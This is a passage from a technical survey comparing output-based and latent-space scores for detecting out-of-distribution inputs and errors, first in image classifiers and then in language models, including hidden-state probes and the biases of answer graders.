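A system can also keep the scores separate and accept a prediction only if it passes a threshold on each. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this on their medical images with a VGG16 network. They first removed predictions below a threshold on the Mahalanobis score, then those below a threshold on MSP. They set each threshold at the 75th percentile of that score on held-out ID images.

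Filtering with MSP alone hardly reduced the share of images with artifacts, and filtering with the Mahalanobis score alone could lower accuracy. When both filters were applied, the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them depended on an artifact.

Requiring images to pass both thresholds raises the rejection rate. If each threshold accepts 95% of ID images, the pair accepts between 90% and 95%, depending on how often both scores reject the same image. Anthony and Kamnitsas did not compare the pair with a single, stricter threshold that rejects the same number of predictions. A stricter MSP threshold would also tend to raise accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from rejecting more predictions. However, a stricter MSP threshold would be less likely to reject images with the artifacts, since these can raise MSP.

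With thresholds fixed in advance, the order of the filters doesn't affect which predictions the system accepts. Running the faster filter first can save computation, because the system can skip the slower score for inputs it has already rejected. With two thresholds, a low Mahalanobis score is also enough to reject an input when MSP is exactly 1, a case in which SIRC ignores the Mahalanobis score. But two thresholds don't define one ranking, so they have no single AUROC. Researchers can instead evaluate a pair of scores, such as energy for OOD inputs and MSP for errors, with the DS-F1 and DS-AURC measures of Li and colleagues (2026).

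### Scoring two parts of the features

CORE, the 2026 score by Yang and colleagues, adds the energy score E to a cosine m. This cosine compares the remainder of h, the part perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector, with the average remainder for that class. CORE standardizes both scores on training data before adding them:

CORE = (E − μ_E)/σ_E + (m − μ_m)/σ_m

Unlike the null-space part of h, the remainder can still change the other classes' logits, and therefore the energy score.

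The table gives AUROC_OOD in percent, averaged over eight OOD sets for each network. The first two networks use CIFAR-100 and the others ImageNet. ComboOOD adds two latent-space scores, Mahalanobis and k-NN.

| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Remainder cosine | 75.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 81.3 |
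| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| NNGuide | 81.5 | 79.0 | 85.9 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 83.0 |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| ComboOOD | 87.7 | 85.1 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |

CORE beat both of its parts on every network. It beat the unit-length Mahalanobis score, which uses no outputs, by 1.3 points on average and by only 0.2 on ViT-B/16. A well-prepared latent-space score may therefore provide much of the benefit of a hybrid.

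The overall ranking also depends on how much training data the scores can use. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues gave every method about 1% of the training images. CORE needs little data because it estimates only one direction per class, but ComboOOD needs much more. With all the training images, ComboOOD rises to 82.4%, 83.7% and 89.9% on the three ImageNet networks. Its mean over all five networks is then 85.8%, compared with 85.3% for CORE, which stores only 8 MB of data and adds almost no computation.

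Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's consistency to the remainder being perpendicular to the part of h along the weight vector. They expect this to make the two scores fail on different inputs. But perpendicular parts can still be correlated across images. The correlation between the two scores on ID images was at most 0.32 on four of the networks and 0.49 on the WideResNet. The two factors in NNGuide had a correlation of 0.75 on the ResNet-18.

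They also say that the sum flags an input if either score is unusually low, but a high energy score can offset a low cosine in the sum. Taking the lower of the two standardized scores would prevent this, and is equivalent to applying the same threshold to each. Yang and colleagues tried a smooth version of this minimum, and its mean AUROC was 83.8%, about one point below the sum. Letting a high score offset a low one seems to help on these benchmarks.

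A combined score can still do worse than one of its parts. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set for the ResNet-18, CORE reached an AUROC of 77.4%, while energy alone reached 79.2%. CORE did worse because CIFAR-10 images resemble the in-distribution images, so their remainders point in similar directions.

The study covers only OOD detection, so CORE's ability to detect misclassifications is unknown. It probably shares some of energy's weakness at that task. Replacing energy with MSP in the sum gave a mean AUROC_OOD of 82.5%, three points above MSP alone. That version might suit a system that must also detect misclassifications.

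### The objection that both kinds measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that combining output and latent scores cannot make OOD detection reliable. A latent-space distance measures whether the features are unusual, and an output-based score measures whether the label is uncertain. Neither measures the probability that the input came from another distribution, which OOD detection requires. Training a classifier only to tell its own classes apart does not require it to learn what is needed to estimate that probability.

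Li and colleagues' simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC_OOD of 0.537. The network had to learn features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share those features with cats.

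Combining scores cannot help in such a case. If dogs and cats produced the same distribution of h, any function of h would have the same distribution for both, so its AUROC for separating them would be 0.5. The logits are a function of h, and so are MSP, the Mahalanobis score, ViM, NNGuide, SIRC and CORE when they use last-layer features.

#### The oracle experiments

To measure how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using labeled examples of both. They did this for two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as OOD sets. They then split the Mahalanobis score's shortfall from a perfect AUROC into parts:

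- Indistinguishable features account for the gap between the oracle's AUROC on held-out images and 1.
- Irrelevant features account for the AUROC that the Mahalanobis score gains when it uses only the most helpful directions, which the researchers found with the help of OOD images.
- Other causes account for the rest.

Removing irrelevant directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the best directions differed between OOD sets. On one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. Selecting directions this way therefore requires knowing which OOD inputs will arrive.

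The problem shrank slowly as network size increased. For ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, indistinguishable features still lowered AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by more than five points.

Li and colleagues call this part of the error irreducible, but a linear oracle can't establish that. If OOD features surrounded the ID features on all sides, no linear classifier could separate them well, but distance from the center could separate them perfectly. The oracle's shortfall is therefore an estimate of the overlap, and a more flexible oracle might find less. An oracle for the last layer also doesn't measure the overlap in earlier layers, which may retain details that the last one has lost.

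*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found the same kind of gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on different benchmarks. It also traced one failure to a benchmark whose OOD set mistakenly included a class from the training data. Fixing this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. An apparently fundamental failure can therefore result from a benchmark error, so each case needs checking.

#### How hybrids did

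Li and colleagues tested ViM and a simple hybrid of their own, which adds standardized MSP and Mahalanobis scores. On Textures, the hybrids did better than either score alone for many networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, they had no consistent advantage. For the vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, ViM did about as well as or worse than the Mahalanobis score alone.

These results conflict less with the gains in the ViM and CORE studies than they may seem to, because large gains on a few OOD sets can raise an average over many, and textures are among the sets where hybrids gain most. The evidence supports using hybrids to avoid the worst failures of a single score, but it doesn't show that they reliably improve detection on every kind of OOD input.

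### Rejecting failures without identifying outliers

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a system often only has to determine whether to trust the label, not whether the input is OOD. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) takes this approach by describing any test data with two distributions, one for inputs the classifier gets right and one for inputs it gets wrong. The wrong group can include ID errors, unfamiliar classes and misread foggy photographs, without distinguishing among them.

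This reply weakens the complaint that output-based scores confuse uncertain labels with OOD inputs. Li and colleagues showed that ImageNet photographs containing several objects get low confidence, and that output-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network likely misclassifies many of these photographs, because the official label names only one of the objects. Rejecting the misclassified photographs along with the OOD images does no harm. The complaint still holds for the photographs that the network classifies correctly.

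The reply also applies to familiar classes whose appearance has changed. If a classifier correctly labels an ape of an unfamiliar breed, the system should accept the label, however unusual the features are. Li and colleagues agree that networks should often handle such changes instead of flagging them.

Combining the scores does not help with the classifier that mistakes dogs for cats. Every label it gives a dog is wrong, so the system should reject dogs under either goal. If the dogs' features match those of correctly classified cats, no threshold on any score computed from those features can reject the dogs and keep the cats. The same applies to OOD images that get a confident label, such as the striped textures, if their features match those of correctly classified images.

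The argument about irrelevant features still applies to combined scores. In *Know When to Abstain*, the ideal score for rejecting failures is the ratio of the densities of correct and wrong predictions, and the density of wrong predictions depends on which new classes arrive. Without examples of those classes, an engineer has to guess which feature directions matter. SIRC's use of the residual is one such guess, which worked for noise but failed for colonoscopy frames.

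The most direct remedy is to train the network with an extra class for everything else, but this requires examples that resemble future OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network classified bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the training classes.

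## Do language models show the same split?

Language models only partly show the same split. In summarization and translation, a latent-space distance detected OOD inputs far better than an output-based score did, while the output-based score predicted output quality better on familiar inputs. Both results match those from image classifiers. Recent studies mostly replace the distance with a probe, a small classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Probes often detect errors better than token probabilities do on familiar data, but this advantage tends to disappear on new data.

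### From one label to a string of tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it works as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. It therefore has logits, softmax probabilities and latent features, which papers on language models call hidden states. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y_1 to y_T, the probability of the answer is

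p(y|x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

This sequence probability is the simplest output-based score, but it falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens has a sequence probability of 0.73 and one of ten tokens has 0.35. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

Both answers have a perplexity of 1.11. Lower perplexity means higher confidence, so the confidence score is negative perplexity. Another score is the negative entropy of the token probabilities, averaged over the answer.

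Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model divides probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris" even though they give the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. In its simplest form, if four of five sampled answers mean Paris and one means Lyon, the entropy is 0.50, however the model phrased them.

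Free-text answers also need a grader to decide whether they are correct. Some graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and others use a second language model. AUROC_f therefore depends on both the grader and the confidence score.

Latent-space scores for text can be unsupervised distances or supervised probes. An unsupervised distance compares hidden states with those of training text, without needing graded answers. A supervised probe is trained on graded answers. For example, a linear probe estimates the probability that an answer is correct as 1/(1 + exp(−(v · h + c))), where h is the hidden state and training sets the vector v and the constant c. Comparing a probe with raw perplexity is unfair because only the probe is trained on labelled errors.

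### Distance against perplexity

Few studies run both tasks on the same language model, but Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) did in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned one model to summarize BBC news articles and trained another to translate English into French. Because there were no classes to separate, they averaged the hidden states over each text and fitted a single Gaussian to the averages from the training data. Their relative Mahalanobis score is the distance to this Gaussian minus the distance to a second one, fitted to general web text. The table gives AUROC_OOD in percent for the summarization model, using the hidden states of its summaries.

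| OOD texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| News from 38 publishers | 66.5 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Reddit stories | 90.9 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Forum discussions | 80.0 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| Casual dialogues | 85.1 | 98.5 | 99.8 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of those articles than in its summaries of BBC articles. For some CNN articles, the model wrote only "All images are copyrighted", a fluent sentence that can have a high probability without summarizing anything.

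Ren and colleagues tested whether the scores could select good outputs. They had people rate summaries from 1 to 5 and used an automatic quality measure for translations. They report Kendall's τ, the share of output pairs that a score orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Without ties, a τ of 0.256 means the score orders 63% of pairs correctly. The distance in the table uses the summary's hidden states for summarization and the input's hidden states for translation.

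| Score | Summaries, familiar | Summaries, all | Translations, familiar | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

On familiar inputs, perplexity predicted summary quality better and the distance predicted it poorly, as with errors in image classification. When the test included OOD texts, combining the two scores worked better than using either alone. Some of that gain comes from differences between datasets, because the combined score discarded Reddit stories and dialogues first, and those had the worst summaries on average. On BBC articles alone, combining the scores did not help.

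The outlier label can be misleading. The relative distance had an AUROC_OOD of only 39% on legal texts, but the model translated them well, so accepting them was the right decision.

A later test of OOD detection had the opposite result. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. Averaged over five OOD sets, AUROC_OOD was 77.6% for perplexity, 67.8% for the Mahalanobis score and 65.3% for k-NN. One likely reason is that perplexity was measured on the incoming text here but on the model's own output in the summarization test, and a model tends to assign high probability to text it generated. A single Gaussian may also fit such varied training data poorly. The paper's own score, which uses attention to pool information across tokens, reached 86.7%. As with images, neither kind of score is always better at OOD detection.

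### Probes on familiar data

The probe studies instead test whether hidden states reveal errors. *ICR Probe* (2025) compares several scores on Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, using four question-answering datasets. One score comes from SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on hidden states. SAPLMA had a higher AUROC than both perplexity and length-normalized entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and averaged 76%, compared with 63% for perplexity and 68% for entropy.

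This differs from the results for image classifiers, where MSP usually beat latent-space scores at finding errors. One reason is that the latent-space scores for images were mostly unsupervised distances, while those for language models were trained with labels. Another is that cross-entropy training pushes MSP toward the probability that the predicted image label is correct, but pushes token probabilities toward how often people write those words next. A language model can therefore assign a higher probability to a popular misconception than to a true answer in unusual words.

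Distance scores still seem to detect errors poorly, even when labels are used to train a probe on them. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes Mahalanobis distances in every layer and gives them to a trained probe. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on five models and seven datasets. Its AUROC averaged 65%, compared with 82% for a linear probe on the final hidden state. Reasoning tasks may be an exception. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts OOD scores to next-token prediction and reports strong error detection on such tasks without training a probe.

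A fairer comparison also trains a classifier on the outputs. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained one on token probabilities, agreement between sampled answers, the answer's text and the prompt, then measured how much hidden states added. The two tasks were recalling identifiers from catalogues of cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses, and answering multiple-choice questions. The table gives AUROC in percent.

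| Model and task | Output classifier | Hidden-state probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 98.89 | 94.38 | 99.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 97.12 | 91.48 | 97.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 81.98 | 82.92 | 84.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 74.65 | 79.16 | 80.61 |

Hidden states added 0.2 to 6 points. The largest gain, for Llama on multiple choice, shrank to 3.9 points when the output classifier received Llama's full explanation as well as the option it chose. Much of a probe's lead over raw perplexity may therefore come from its training labels rather than from information that only hidden states contain.

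### Moving a probe to a new dataset

In the probe literature, "OOD" usually means testing a probe on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. The task is still to find errors, not to detect OOD inputs.

Srey and colleagues had three models write about people, artworks, cities, films and other subjects, then used other language models to split the texts into single claims and grade them. They trained a linear probe on 256 graded claims from biographies and tested it on other claims from the same set and on eight other sets. The table gives AUROC in percent. Entropy and semantic entropy were used without training.

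| Model | Test claims | Probe | Entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | same set | 78.2 | 66.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | eight new sets | 62.0 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | same set | 74.1 | 69.1 | 72.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | eight new sets | 59.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | same set | 66.1 | 75.6 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | eight new sets | 56.2 | 66.2 | 63.4 |

On the new sets, entropy beat the probe for all three models, although the gap for Gemma is small enough to be due to chance. For Llama, entropy was better even on the probe's own set. Part of the probe's decline may be due to the grading rather than the change of subject, because the judge had reference texts only for the original biographies.

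Probes also perform worse when the test dataset is of a different type from the training dataset. On Qwen-3-8B, a probe using the average hidden state had a mean AUROC of 79.7% when trained and tested on different datasets of the same type, such as trivia and then science questions. The mean was 64.0% when the datasets were of different types, such as trivia and then multiple choice.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to study this decline. They measured the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets and 0.32 after training on one dataset from a different task. Sequence probability scored 0.57 throughout because it needs no training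 data. The only trained method to beat it on new data was a hybrid, which scored 0.02 higher under the mildest shift.

On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance, and the same probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.12 or less on other data. New probes trained on each dataset could still work, so the hidden states still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed.

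Stacey and colleagues also built a hybrid that weights the probe by an input's distance from the training data. The probe and sequence probability get equal weight for the closest inputs, and the probe's weight falls to zero for any input farther away than the median training example. The design resembles SIRC, which adjusts MSP mainly for inputs with unusual features. On Llama's short answers, the hybrid scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than either part alone, and matched sequence probability under the larger shifts. It did not help on long answers, where sequence probability was not a useful fallback.

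### Graders that favor short answers

ROUGE-L, a common grader, combines the share of an answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because only one of its six words matches. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the grader marks the longer answer wrong.

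Sequence probability also penalizes long answers, so a grader that wrongly rejects correct long answers inflates its AUROC. Suppose half of 100 short answers and half of 100 long answers are correct. A score that only ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.50. If the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 correct long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.60. Random grading mistakes would pull AUROCs toward 0.5 without favoring any score.

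Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that errors in grading answers bias a score's AUROC when they correlate with that score. They tested eight scores with seven graders, on four models and four datasets. When the graders used word overlap or text similarity, answer length alone was competitive with genuine confidence scores. When the graders were language models, length ranked last. The language-model graders agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers.

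Judges still need checking. On science questions, Srey and colleagues found that ROUGE-L agreed with a person on 55% of answers, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 94%. But Gemini marked every claim in a sample about books as true, so they used another judge for the longer texts.

Probes are especially prone to this problem because they learn from the grader's labels. On long medical answers, Stacey and colleagues trained one probe with labels from a language-model judge and another with labels from AlignScore, a model that checks whether two texts agree. When AlignScore graded the test, the probe trained on the judge's labels scored −0.08 on familiar data, and the probe trained on AlignScore's labels scored 0.39. At least one of the graders must be a poor measure of correctness, and a probe trained on its labels can learn its errors.

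### Probes that learn the topic

A probe can also get a high AUROC by detecting which questions are hard. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 geography questions correctly but only 30 of 100 algebra questions. A probe that detects only the subject, and gives every geography answer the same high score and every algebra answer the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.81. Within each subject its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

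This effect is milder on real benchmarks. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests a probe for detecting statements that a source document does not support. The probe's AUROC was 89.4% with all tasks pooled and 85.9% when averaged over separate tasks. The pooled figure is higher because the tasks have different error rates.

Some probes predict whether a model will succeed before it answers. *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses hidden states from just after the model has read the question. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), this worked better than chance on trivia but less well on mathematics. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a similar probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming problem would pass, with an AUROC of 88.1%, compared with 65.7% for prompt length alone. Such a probe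 can help decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but it gives every answer to the same question the same score.

The identifier task of Li and colleagues allowed a different shortcut. A classifier that saw only the identifiers in an answer had an AUROC of 98.3% for Qwen. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were fake.

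Shortcuts like these would help explain why probes fail on new data, but models may also represent correctness differently from task to task. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right ones, using 50 questions. Scoring answers along this direction gave an AUROC of 69.3%, compared with 57.8% for token probability. In two small models, the directions for science questions, biology exams and common misconceptions were almost perpendicular, so a probe for one would be of little use on another. The researchers have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may have revised these claims.

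The most direct way to control for topic and difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with hidden states from early in a model's reasoning. Across different questions, the hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.
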